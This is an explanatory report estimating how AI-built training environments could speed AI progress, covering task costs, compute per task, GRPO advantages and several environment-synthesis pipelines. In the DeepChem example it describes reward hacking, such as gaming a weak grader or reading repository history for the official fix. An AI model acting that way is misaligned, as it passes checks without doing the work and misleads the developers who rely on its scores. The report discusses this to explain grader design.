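# How much AI-built training environments could speed up AI progress

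## What training environments are and what the question asks

A training environment is a simulated workplace in which a language model practises tasks. It might be a code repository with a terminal, a copy of a travel-booking website or a spreadsheet program full of sales data. The model's actions change the files or pages, and at the end a program or another model scores the result. AI developers use the scores to adjust the model. This way of training is called reinforcement learning.

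People have written most environments so far, at considerable expense. AI systems now help with that work and sometimes do all of it. The question is how much faster AI would progress if they took it over. No published study isolates this effect, so an estimate has to combine measurements of the separate steps between a cheaper environment and a more capable model with assumptions about how those steps fit together.

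### One coding task from start to finish

Developers first pre-train a language model on a very large body of text, from which it learns to predict the next word. This sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each possible next word is. Reinforcement learning then changes the weights according to what the model does. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for the research institute Epoch AI, trace the current wave to OpenAI's o1, which learned from maths and coding problems with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero with rewards based only on fixed rules, such as whether the final answer matched the correct one. The training used no human-written examples of reasoning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

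*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) includes the full text of one coding task. The task starts from a bug report about DeepChem, an open-source Python library for machine learning in chemistry. A user stored a dataset of ten rows and removed one, but when the user checked the dataset's dimensions, the library still returned ten rows, although the stored data held nine.

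The *environment* here is a snapshot of DeepChem's code from before the repair, inside a container (a sealed-off software package that behaves much like a separate computer), with a command line and tools for searching and editing files. The *task* is one objective within that environment. It consists of a prompt, here the text of the bug report, and a *grader*, the test suite, program or judging model that scores an attempt. The grader for the DeepChem task is a short test that repeats the user's steps and passes only if the library reports nine rows, so it fails on the original code.

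The model now makes ten separate attempts, each called a *rollout*. In a typical rollout, the model might list the files, write a small script that reproduces the bug, open the file that handles datasets, edit it, run the script again and submit. The reference solution adds one line. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words with some randomness. In one it may find that line, in another it may edit the wrong function, and in a third it may use up its 40 allowed turns.

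When a rollout ends, the grader runs the test and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. (Golubev and colleagues also subtract a penalty for long rollouts, which this example ignores.) The share of rollouts that succeed is the task's *pass rate* for that model. The training program then compares the ten scores and adjusts the weights to make the words in the better attempts more probable and the words in the worse attempts less probable. It treats every word in a rollout the same way, because the only score arrives at the end and doesn't show which step mattered. The updated model then attempts the next batch of tasks.

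Golubev and colleagues repeated this cycle more than 100 times, starting with 300 tasks per round. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, solved 11% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts raised its score to 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. Both steps used the same environments and graders.

Rollouts take up most of the time in such a cycle. *Dockerless* (2026) timed 7,680 rollouts in a coding run. The model's work took an average of 2,308 seconds, about 38 minutes, while grading took 41 to 180 seconds. A cheaper environment does not shorten the time the model spends working.

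The DeepChem grader also has a weakness. Coding graders usually combine tests that failed before the repair with tests that passed before it and should still pass afterwards. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a score of 1 only if every test of both kinds passes. The DeepChem task has no tests of the second kind, so a patch that fixed the row count but broke another part of the library would earn full marks. So would a patch that simply subtracted one from the row count whenever someone edited a dataset.

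A patch like that would be *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score from the grader without doing the intended task. Training reinforces it just as it reinforces honest work, because the update depends only on the score. A common method in coding tasks is to look through the repository's history, which may contain the official fix, so Song and colleagues blocked the two commands that display past changes. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a good environment.

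### When a task teaches nothing

Many training runs use a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It turns each rollout's score into a weight, the "advantage", which sets the direction and strength of the push:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of ten rollouts pass, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each pass then gets (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = +2, and each failure gets (0 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = −0.5. The table applies the formula to other results.

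| Passes out of 10 | Weight on each pass | Weight on each failure | Total weight, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.00 | −0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | +2.00 | −0.50 | 8 |
| 5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 10 |
| 9 | +0.33 | −3.00 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | none | 0 |

In the top and bottom rows, all scores are equal, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, and the rollouts don't change the model. Song and colleagues drop the division and compare each score with the average of the other rollouts in the group, but equal scores still give an advantage of zero.

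*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, under some simplifying assumptions, the maximum strength of the update grows with the spread of scores in the group and is largest when half the attempts pass and half fail. This limits how strong the signal can be but doesn't guarantee that it is good. A single pass among nine failures gets a weight of 3 even if the model found the answer by luck, a problem that *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) discusses.

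*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which training used only 190 maths problems that a small model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantage vanished, and what remained of the update came mostly from a penalty term that keeps a model close to its starting version.

Developers respond by discarding such tasks. *DAPO* (2025) drops every group with uniform scores and samples more tasks until the batch is full. When the researchers added this rule, the last in a series of changes, their model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42% to 50%. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews some newer methods that do extract a signal from uniform groups, for instance from how uncertain the model was at each word. So a task with a pass rate of 0% or 100% teaches the model nothing under plain group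 comparison, but this isn't true of every method.

Very hard tasks are nearly as bad as impossible ones. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of ten rollouts contains no success about 82% of the time. With 64 rollouts, that falls to about 27%, but the extra rollouts use more compute. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) builds on this by varying the number of rollouts with task difficulty. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

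A task's pass rate depends on the model attempting it and changes as the model improves. Golubev and colleagues started with 7,249 tasks. Before the second stage of training, they removed tasks that had reached a success rate of two thirds and tasks the model had never solved, leaving 2,028. The 72% they removed included tasks that were broken or too hard for the model, as well as tasks that had become too easy for it. Even so, one training run used up a large share of the tasks. Developers therefore continually need new tasks at the edge of what the current model can do.

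### Why someone has to build environments

Pre-training could use text that people had already written for other reasons, because a model can practice predicting the next word of any sentence and the text contains the answer. Reinforcement learning needs something that responds to what the model does. The published fix for DeepChem shows which line was right, but it cannot return an error message when a model tries a wrong one. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the same contrast in their survey of the field, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. A fixed dataset has a fixed difficulty and never shows the model the consequences of its own mistakes.

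The real world does react, but Li and colleagues list the reasons for not training there: cost, danger, private data and the impossibility of repeating a situation exactly. Exact repetition matters a great deal for group comparison, because ten rollouts are comparable only if they begin from the same state, and nobody can rewind a company's live customer database ten times. So someone has to write a copy of the software, fill it with believable records and devise a way to check the outcome. Even for code, where the raw material is in public repositories, each old version has to install and run again. Song and colleagues used about 13,000 container images.

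Sources use "environment" and "task" loosely, which makes their counts hard to compare. Barber and Denain found that an imitation of an office program may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has just one, and that some people call every task an environment. Among the datasets that Song and colleagues used, SWE-smith has about twice as many tasks as SWE-rebench (14,103 versus 6,542) but far fewer container images (114 versus 6,542).

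### Cheaper environments, useful tasks and faster progress

Three quantities are easy to confuse in discussions of AI-built environments: how much the cost of an environment falls, how much the supply of useful training material grows, and how much faster capabilities advance. Environments could become much cheaper without capabilities advancing much faster.

In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $10 million on tasks at $1,000 each and gets 10,000 tasks, all of them useful. AI then cuts the cost to $100 per task, so the same money buys 100,000. But 70,000 of these repeat one another, have graders that a model can fool, or have a pass rate of 0% or 100%. That leaves 30,000 useful tasks, three times as many as before, even though the cost per task fell tenfold.

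Tripling the supply of useful tasks could speed up the developer's model progress by 3% or by 50%, and the first two quantities don't determine which. Each of the 30,000 useful tasks still needs rollouts, which the developer may not have the chips to run, and the model might have learned the same skills anyway. But the gain in useful material may be larger than the cost figures suggest if AI can build environments for long or specialised work that no affordable team of people could produce.

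### The units of progress

Statements about the speed of progress need a unit, and three are in common use.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms and data. If a developer triples its training compute and also finds a method that reaches the same result with half the compute, its effective compute rises sixfold. Better environments can count as an efficiency gain, measured by how much more compute the developer would have needed to train an equally good model on the old training material.

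The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a single score for each model that Epoch AI calculates from results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. The calculation estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 150 does not mean that a model is "a quarter better" than one at 120.

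The *time horizon*, a measure from the research organisation METR, describes a model's ability by the length of tasks it can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself works. The horizon at an 80% success rate is shorter. Researchers usually describe progress by how long the time horizon takes to double. If this doubling time fell from six months to four, progress would be 1.5 times as fast.

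There is no fixed rate for converting between these units. The ECI and the time horizon also share a bias, because both are based on tasks with clear scores, like those in training environments. Barber and Denain mention environments modelled directly on well-known benchmarks. Training on those may raise a model's measured score more than its usefulness for messier work.

### A gain in level or a gain in rate

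Suppose the best model's ECI score rises by 10 points a year before AI-built environments come into use. The environments could add 5 points once, after which progress returns to its old pace. Or they could raise the pace to 15 points a year. The table gives the total rise in each case, again with invented numbers.

| Years after the change | Old pace | One-time gain of 5 points | Pace of 15 points a year |
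|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 45 | 60 |

After one year, the one-time gain and the faster pace look identical. After four years, the one-time gain leaves the developer half a year ahead of where it would have been, while the faster pace leaves it two years ahead. One good year after a developer introduces AI-built environments is therefore weak evidence for a lasting speed-up.

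The kind of gain to expect depends partly on how quickly models outgrow their training tasks. A one-time drop in cost lets a developer build a larger stock of environments, but the model will outgrow many of them after training. If the next stock is no harder or more varied, the gain is in the level of progress and not its rate. For the rate to stay higher, AI would have to keep supplying tasks at the edge of each new model's ability faster than people could have, and developers would need the compute to use them. *Self-sustaining acceleration* is a stronger claim. It means that the pace would keep increasing from year to year even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing.

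## What environments cost beside the compute they use

Developers pay once to build an environment, then pay for computing time whenever a model practises in it. Using AI to build environments could save at most the building cost, and how much that saving would matter depends on the computing cost. Figures for building costs come mostly from interviews, while those for computing costs come from people whose estimates differ.

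### Prices for tasks and copied software

The latest survey of prices for single tasks appears to be Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people, published in January 2026. Several interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. Prices of $20,000 are rare and apply to especially complex software engineering tasks. The sample is small, and some of the interviewees sell environments. Their answers also describe tasks that AI developers buy from outside companies, not tasks built by the developers' own staff.

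The software around a task is a separate cost. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) put a copy of an ordinary website at about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging program. If 200 tasks share one copy, the website copy adds $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack copy adds $1,500. If each task itself costs $500, the copy would make up a sixth of the total cost for the website and three quarters for Slack.

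These figures are prices, which can be far above the cost of production. Two founders told Barber and Denain that a buyer pays four to five times as much for an exclusive deal, so a $300 task could sell for $1,200 to $1,500 for the same work. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* says American developers want exclusivity to keep their training methods secret and stop rivals from training on the same material. A second sale costs the vendor almost nothing. Barber and Denain don't separate exclusive from ordinary prices, so part of the tenfold spread between $200 and $2,000 may reflect exclusivity rather than quality. A developer whose own AI systems built its tasks would avoid this premium.

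Environments also become outdated, some faster than others. Kourabi and Patel describe website copies as one-time purchases that developers reuse for later models. But according to ChinaTalk, a vendor's product loses value as models improve, which gives vendors a reason to sell it widely and early. Jerry Wu runs Halluminate, which sells simulated financial work. He estimates that environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving the leading models, Inc. Russia reports. If building costs rose in proportion to complexity, a useful task would become roughly three to four times as expensive every year. Wu has a commercial interest in that estimate, but models do outgrow their training tasks.

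### Yearly spending

In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute in 2026, about $19 billion. The first figure is about 5% of the second, but the two are for different companies, and Anthropic may not have spent the amount it discussed.

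Anthropic's IPO filing makes it possible to compare spending on environments and compute within one company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 as $8.95 billion. It estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion a year on environments, six months of that spending would be $500 million, equal to at most about 8% of the bill for those three uses. The percentage would be higher if compared with training compute alone, because the $5.93 billion includes Anthropic staff's everyday use of Claude.

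Actual spending may have been much lower. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and that this will likely grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If spending started at $50 million, it would reach $150 million to $250 million a year, or about 1 to 2% of the cost of the same compute.

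The available evidence on contracts fits the lower figure better. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, most of which have fewer than 20 employees. Barber and Denain's interviewees described contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter. Fifteen vendors at $2 million each a quarter would receive $120 million a year. To spend $1 billion, Anthropic would need much larger contracts, heavy purchases from the big data suppliers, or a large operation of its own to build environments. All of these are possible. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Surge, one of the big suppliers, has yearly revenue of close to $1 billion, although it sells other training data too.

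Later figures show that the market has grown:

- Scale AI, another data supplier, said in February 2026 that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning. Six months earlier, the share was probably less than a quarter, its head of product for this work told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*.
- Halluminate, which has nine employees, claims revenue of more than $50 million a year. It counts four of the five large American developers of closed models among its customers.
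- American vendors sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese developers, by ChinaTalk's estimate, and environments make up part of it.
- The training-data company micro1 said in October 2026 that it would spend $1 billion on company data from which to build practice environments, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports.

These sums can't be added together because some cover other data as well as environments, micro1's is a planned amount, and several come from companies that benefit from looking large. The sums make it plausible that the whole industry spends more than $1 billion a year on environments, but they don't show that any single developer does.

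### How much compute one task uses

The best-known estimate of compute per task comes from Mechanize, a company that builds software engineering environments. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) starts with the length of a rollout in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A rollout on SWE-bench Verified took about 20,000 tokens, while the most advanced training tasks of August 2025 averaged around 100,000 in Mechanize's experience. Epoch AI had observed that such lengths were growing about fivefold a year, so Mechanize expected 500,000 tokens a year later.

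For the price, they took the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged customers for the output of its model Grok 4. They assumed 64 rollouts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, and five uses of each task across research and production runs:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per rollout

$7.50 × 64 rollouts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the life of the task

With 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $480 over the life of the task. This matches their claim that developers were already wasting money in August 2025 if they paid much less than $500 for a task.

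Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates only $10 to $1,000 of compute per task in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He assumes 100 to 1,000 rollouts over a task's life, at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize assumes 320 rollouts (64 in each of five runs), well within his range, so the disagreement is about the cost per rollout. Greenblatt expects that cost to be lower on average because developers also train on many smaller tasks and models don't need long reasoning on most of them. He also thinks the prices customers pay could easily be three times the developer's compute cost.

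The table applies these two objections to Mechanize's calculation, always with 320 rollouts.

| Tokens per rollout | Price per million tokens | Cost per rollout | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $15 | $7.50 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 | $5 | $2.50 | $800 |
| 100,000 | $15 | $1.50 | $480 |
| 100,000 | $5 | $0.50 | $160 |
| 20,000 | $5 | $0.10 | $32 |

Together, the objections bring the figure well inside Greenblatt's range. He accepts that the gap is smaller for the hardest software tasks, where long rollouts are normal. The cost also depends on the number of rollouts. With groups of ten, as Golubev and colleagues used, the cost in the first row would be $75 per training run instead of $480.

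Whether to remove the mark-up depends on what the developer would otherwise do with its chips. Erdil and colleagues use the selling price because a chip that is busy with training can't serve a paying customer. This is reasonable for a company that is short of chips, and Anthropic says in its filing that customer demand exceeds its available compute. But the company spends far less cash on a rollout than the selling price suggests. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and took in $16.29 billion in revenue, a mark-up of nearly seven times, which is more than twice Greenblatt's figure. A year earlier, serving customers took 88 cents of every dollar of revenue, so there was hardly any mark-up.

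### Whether a good task should cost thousands of dollars

Erdil and colleagues conclude from the $2,400 figure that developers should pay thousands of dollars for each task. They reason that tasks and compute are *complements*, meaning each is worth little without the other, so a developer that saves money on tasks wastes the much more expensive chips that run them.

This argument is stronger when the compute used on each task costs more. Suppose a developer can buy a task for $100 or a better one for $1,000. If each uses $2,400 of compute, the better task raises the total cost from $2,500 to $3,400, so it is worth buying if the model learns at least 36% more from it. If each uses only $160 of compute, the total rises from $260 to $1,160, and the model would have to learn about four and a half times as much.

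Greenblatt accepts part of the argument. He thinks the amount spent on each environment could reasonably be within a factor of ten or so of its compute cost. But he expects developers to actually spend around ten times less on environments than on reinforcement learning compute, and wouldn't be surprised by a large gap. Developers can buy more compute from an industry that already operates at enormous scale, but it is hard to build many more environments quickly without wasting money. Outsiders can't yet check his expectation against public spending figures, because Anthropic's filing doesn't separate reinforcement learning from its other research compute.

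Mechanize also treats price as a sign of quality. That makes sense when people do the work, because a higher price pays for more hours or better specialists. But if AI could build an equally good task for $50, complementarity would give the developer no reason to pay more. Erdil and colleagues instead predicted that developers would turn away from automatically generated tasks and low-paid contractors and towards full-time specialists who spend months on the work. Mechanize sells environments of this kind, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. The forecast is therefore partly a sales pitch, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

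In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues expected developers to pay "a few thousand dollars per task" for their flagship models within about a year. In January 2026, Barber and Denain found that the usual range topped out at $2,000. The geometric mean of that range is about $630, close to the $500 that Mechanize had considered the sensible minimum for 2025. Greenblatt thought the forecast was too high for the average environment, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, which would mean a few hundred dollars at most. The January 2026 prices fell between the two estimates.

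August 2026 has passed, and no newer survey of prices has appeared. The industry's revenue has grown, but that may be because vendors sold more tasks, rather than more expensive ones. The existing survey also leaves out tasks that developers produce automatically from public code. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub. Tasks like these lower the average cost. So the forecast has come true for some tasks, but there is no good evidence that it has for the typical task.

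### What a billion dollars buys

In 2025, Greenblatt estimated that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion that year and Anthropic perhaps $6 billion. He thought a company might reasonably put 5% of its spending into environments, which would be $1.5 billion for OpenAI and $300 million for Anthropic. The $1 billion under discussion at Anthropic would have been a sixth of its estimated 2025 spending.

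The first two columns below follow Redwood Research's arithmetic for a budget of $1 billion. The other two add the compute needed to use every environment, with one task in each, at two of the costs worked out above.

| Price per environment | Number bought | Compute at $160 each | Compute at $2,400 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | $1.6 billion | $24 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | $160 million | $2.4 billion |
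| $10,000 | 100,000 | $16 million | $240 million |

Ten million environments at the higher compute cost would need more than OpenAI's entire projected research compute for 2026. That combination is unlikely, because $100 environments will usually hold short tasks and $10,000 environments will usually hold long ones. Still, the table shows that the same budget can lead to very different compute bills.

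One billion dollars is large compared with known purchases. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, according to Kourabi and Patel. Three hundred of them at $20,000 each would cost $6 million. If DeepSeek had paid $1,000 for each of its 24,667 coding tasks, it would have spent about $25 million.

Greenblatt equates $100 with about one hour of a decent software engineer's time. That is very little time to build an environment from nothing, but he expects people to build many similar environments together. For example, an engineer might spend 500 hours, or $50,000, on a simulated warehouse and a program that varies the orders, stock levels and delivery problems. If this produces 500 tasks, each costs $100. Greenblatt guesses that a good new class of environments takes human engineers a few days, though he says he is unsure. Varying an existing environment costs little, but building one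 for a new kind of work takes much of the labour again, so the number of environments in a budget is a poor guide to how many different skills a model can practise.

### Where the human work goes

At $100 an hour, the usual price of $200 to $2,000 pays for two to 20 hours of work, or fewer after the vendor's margin. Interviewees and industry analysts describe which parts of the work are difficult but don't say how many hours each takes.

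One task from a Halluminate test set gives an idea of the work involved. An AI agent has to prepare changes to a contract using 160 files, 21 emails in nine threads and the minutes of four meetings. The terms of the deal change, so the agent must find the latest instructions and leave the other clauses alone. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% on the set. Specialists who work on such deals wrote and checked the tasks, and a training task of the same kind would need much the same preparation.

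The first step is choosing a task like this, which takes knowledge of both the profession and the models. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that subject expertise and prompting skill matter more here than training in machine learning. One researcher suggested that a heavy user of AI coding tools may be better than an AI researcher at finding what current models can't quite do. Plato, a company in San Francisco, pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations. These professionals charge high hourly rates, but one founder said that finding them "isn't that hard".

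The engineering is often more routine. Vendors hire overseas developers to copy websites, and Kourabi and Patel describe much of this work as rote. But cheap copies can be poor. A researcher at an AI developer complained to Barber and Denain that many people use AI to produce buggy websites that are useless for training. For coding tasks, the code itself can cost more than the labour. ChinaTalk reports that vendors spend large sums on companies' private code, and Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed startups just to get their code. Automating the engineering would not remove the expense of buying code.

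The cost of grading depends on the subject. Code often comes with tests that a builder can reuse. In law, medicine or finance, specialists may have to write the expected solution and a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or model uses to judge the answer. According to Kourabi and Patel, people still wrote most rubrics in January 2026, though some companies were trying to get models to write them.

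Someone then has to check the result, which takes many more hours. A founder told Barber and Denain that making a grader resistant to reward hacking takes many rounds of revision. If no model ever solves a task, the task may be impossible. To rule this out, a second specialist has to solve it without seeing the answer, so the builder pays for expert time twice.

Interviewees complained most about management. One founder called maintaining quality while expanding "the number one bottleneck", and another said it was the only thing holding back the company's revenue. Good supervisors are scarce, and they have to motivate contractors and keep them from handing the work to a language model. Buyers have management costs too. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic makes its vendors follow common technical standards in most fields and has built a platform for dealing with them. OpenAI is building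 an in-house team to reduce its reliance on outside suppliers, which would also spare it from paying their margins.

The savings from AI therefore depend on which parts of the work it can do. A hypothetical $1,000 task might need ten hours of human work: two for choosing and writing the task, two for engineering, one for the grader, four for checks and repairs, and one for management. If AI did the engineering for free, the cost would fall to $800. If it also wrote the grader and halved the time spent on checks and repairs, the cost would fall to $500. Cutting the cost tenfold would leave only one hour of human work, so AI would also have to do most of the choosing, checking and managing.

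## How AI systems build environments

In *environment synthesis*, AI systems write environments, tasks and graders with little or no human authorship. Research teams have published several pipelines that do this. Each uses a fixed series of prompts and programs to turn starting material into working environments. The starting material ranges from a list of website names to millions of code changes, and it largely determines how much human work remains.

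### From 100 website names to 1,000 environments

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a pipeline that starts with only the names of 100 popular websites. OpenAI's GPT-5 expands these into 1,000 scenarios, or short descriptions of websites and apps. Some are real services, such as Gmail and Jira, and others are invented, such as a management program for veterinary practices. The pipeline rejects news sites and other services that people mainly read, because an environment needs data that a model can change. It also removes near-duplicates and limits common categories such as online shopping.

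Next, GPT-5 writes ten tasks for each scenario, before any of the software exists. Commercial software projects often follow the same order, with users' requirements determining what programmers build. Each task must be achievable through function calls rather than by clicking on a page, and the user is assumed to be logged in already.

Suppose one task at the veterinary practice is to move a dog's vaccination from Tuesday to Friday. GPT-5 designs a database with tables for pets and appointments, then fills it with the records the task needs, including the dog and its Tuesday appointment. It then writes the tools, one of which must change an appointment's date. GPT-5 specifies each tool's name, inputs and outputs before writing the code, because in trials it produced inconsistent tools when it wrote the code directly. The average environment has 18 to 19 database tables, 35 tools and about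 2,000 lines of code.

The last component is the grader. For each task, GPT-5 writes a function that compares the database before and after a rollout and lists what changed. During training, GPT-5 uses this list and the record of the rollout to assign a score of 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise.

A program runs the database, the records and the tool code as soon as GPT-5 has written them. If something fails, the error message goes back to GPT-5 for another try, up to five times. The three components succeeded 87 to 88% of the time and needed about 1.1 attempts on average. To pass, however, the tool software only has to start, respond and list its tools. If a component still fails after all the retries, the pipeline keeps the best attempt and continues. No step discards bad environments, so all 1,000 remain.

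Many AI-built environments have faults. Wang and colleagues had two other models inspect 100 environments. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83. Most bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, but GPT-5.1 rated 14% of the tasks impossible to complete, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 12% impossible. The trained models never solved about a quarter of their training tasks, so they could learn little from those tasks except through partial credit.

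GPT-5's fees came to $57.09 per 100 samples. If a sample is one environment with its ten tasks, that is 57 cents per environment and about 6 cents per task. If the $2.21 listed for graders covers 100 tasks rather than 100 environments, an environment costs about 77 cents. Specifying the tools accounted for 42% of the fees and the graders for 4%. People charge thousands of times more for a typical task, but the tasks they sell are different. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed an average of only 8.5 steps per task in these environments, and the fees exclude the researchers' work on the prompts.

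The judging also costs money every time a model trains. Judging with GPT-5 cost about $1.80 per training step, or $173 for a run of 96 steps. By comparison, the 526 environments that Wang and colleagues used for training cost about $300 to build.

They used GRPO, a group comparison method, to train three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The training set contained 3,315 tasks, none modelled on a benchmark. The table gives scores before and after training, with model sizes in billions of weights.

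| Model | Function calling (BFCLv3) | Customer service (τ²-bench) | Real online tools (MCP-Universe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 54.9 → 64.5 | 15.8 → 22.6 | 6.2 → 6.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 53.8 → 65.9 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 6.7 → 11.2 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 61.3 → 70.2 | 36.7 → 39.0 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

Every score rose, but the 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on the simplest function-calling tasks and only 1.1 on the hardest. Some of the improvement may come from learning the format of a tool call, because training ended any rollout with a malformed call and scored it −1, and the researchers adapted the benchmarks to the same format. Format probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because models trained on the same tasks with GPT-5 simulating the software's replies scored lower on function calling at every model size.

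Using a stronger model to build environments may produce more code that runs without making bugs much less common, at least when the pipeline only tests whether the code runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote working environment code 99% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5 and 77% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model. However, an inspection found bugs in 89% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's environments, and all of Qwen's had bugs.

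### Environments from existing code

A pipeline that starts from public code already has the software and the problem, but it still has to make old code run, test the repair and describe what was wrong. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, collected 6 million pull requests from 5,200 Python projects. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer proposes to a project, usually with a description. Their pipeline, Scale-SWE, divides the work among three agents, which are language models that use tools and respond to the results.

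The first agent builds the environment. It starts in a container with a copy of the project, follows the installation instructions and fixes the errors that come up. A model then turns the agent's commands into a recipe for rebuilding the container. Doing this for every pull request would use too much compute, so the agent builds at most ten containers per project. The pipeline tests each remaining pull request in the container built for the pull request with the closest number, and discards any that fail. Each project yields 19 tasks on average.

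A test-writing agent then writes, runs and revises tests inside the container. The median task has two tests that fail before the repair and 68 that should pass both before and after it. A patch that breaks another part of the program is therefore much less likely to earn full marks than in the DeepChem example.

The remaining agent writes the problem statement. Developers often describe a change after making it, so their descriptions can give away the solution. The agent also needs to see the tests, because a test may call a function that doesn't exist yet, and a solver couldn't guess its name. Zhao and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro for this agent because it revealed fewer solutions, and DeepSeek's models for the other two agents.

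The pipeline keeps a task only if its tests give the right results before and after the original repair. This left 100,000 tasks, or one for every 60 pull requests. The ratio is not a failure rate, because a model had already filtered out low-quality pull requests. Four doctoral students checked 100 of these tasks by hand and found 94 valid. The only other human work was the design of the pipeline and the code itself, which developers had written for their own purposes.

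To test the tasks as training material, Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt 25,000 of them five times each. They kept the 71,498 successful attempts and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct to imitate them, without any reinforcement learning. The model's score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 22% to 64%. (One passage of the paper gives 60%.)

Older tasks would have produced most of the 42-point gain. When the researchers repeated the procedure with two older datasets, SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, the model reached about 55% each time. Imitating DeepSeek-V3.2 on older tasks would therefore have added about 33 points, and Scale-SWE's tasks added about nine more. The trained model still scored below DeepSeek-V3.2, which scores 73%.

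Other teams have improved individual steps. The building agent in *SWE-Universe* (2026) can test its own grader as it works by switching the code between its broken and repaired versions. On pull requests set aside for testing, this kind of checking raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) works out once per project how to install and test the code, then reuses that procedure for all of the project's tasks. It produced more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages from over 3,600 projects.

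### Simulated services from old tasks and tool manuals

Public code offers little practice in booking flights or handling refunds. Two pipelines build simulated services for such work, though neither starts from nothing.

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts with two existing collections of tasks. A model infers the setting each task belongs to. For example, a request to reschedule a flight implies a ticketing system with passengers, flights and bookings. The model then plans the data, rules and tools and writes the code, much as GPT-5 does in Agent World Model.

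EnvScaler tests its environments far more thoroughly. One model makes 100 tool calls, some of them deliberately wrong, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. Another reads the code and the results and judges whether the software behaved as it should. The pipeline discards any environment that passes fewer than 85% of these checks. It ended with 191 environments and about 7,000 tasks. Each environment costs an average of $1.02 in model fees, including 77 cents for testing, and each task, with its starting data and grader, adds about 6 cents. At those averages, the collection cost about $640, excluding rejected environments.

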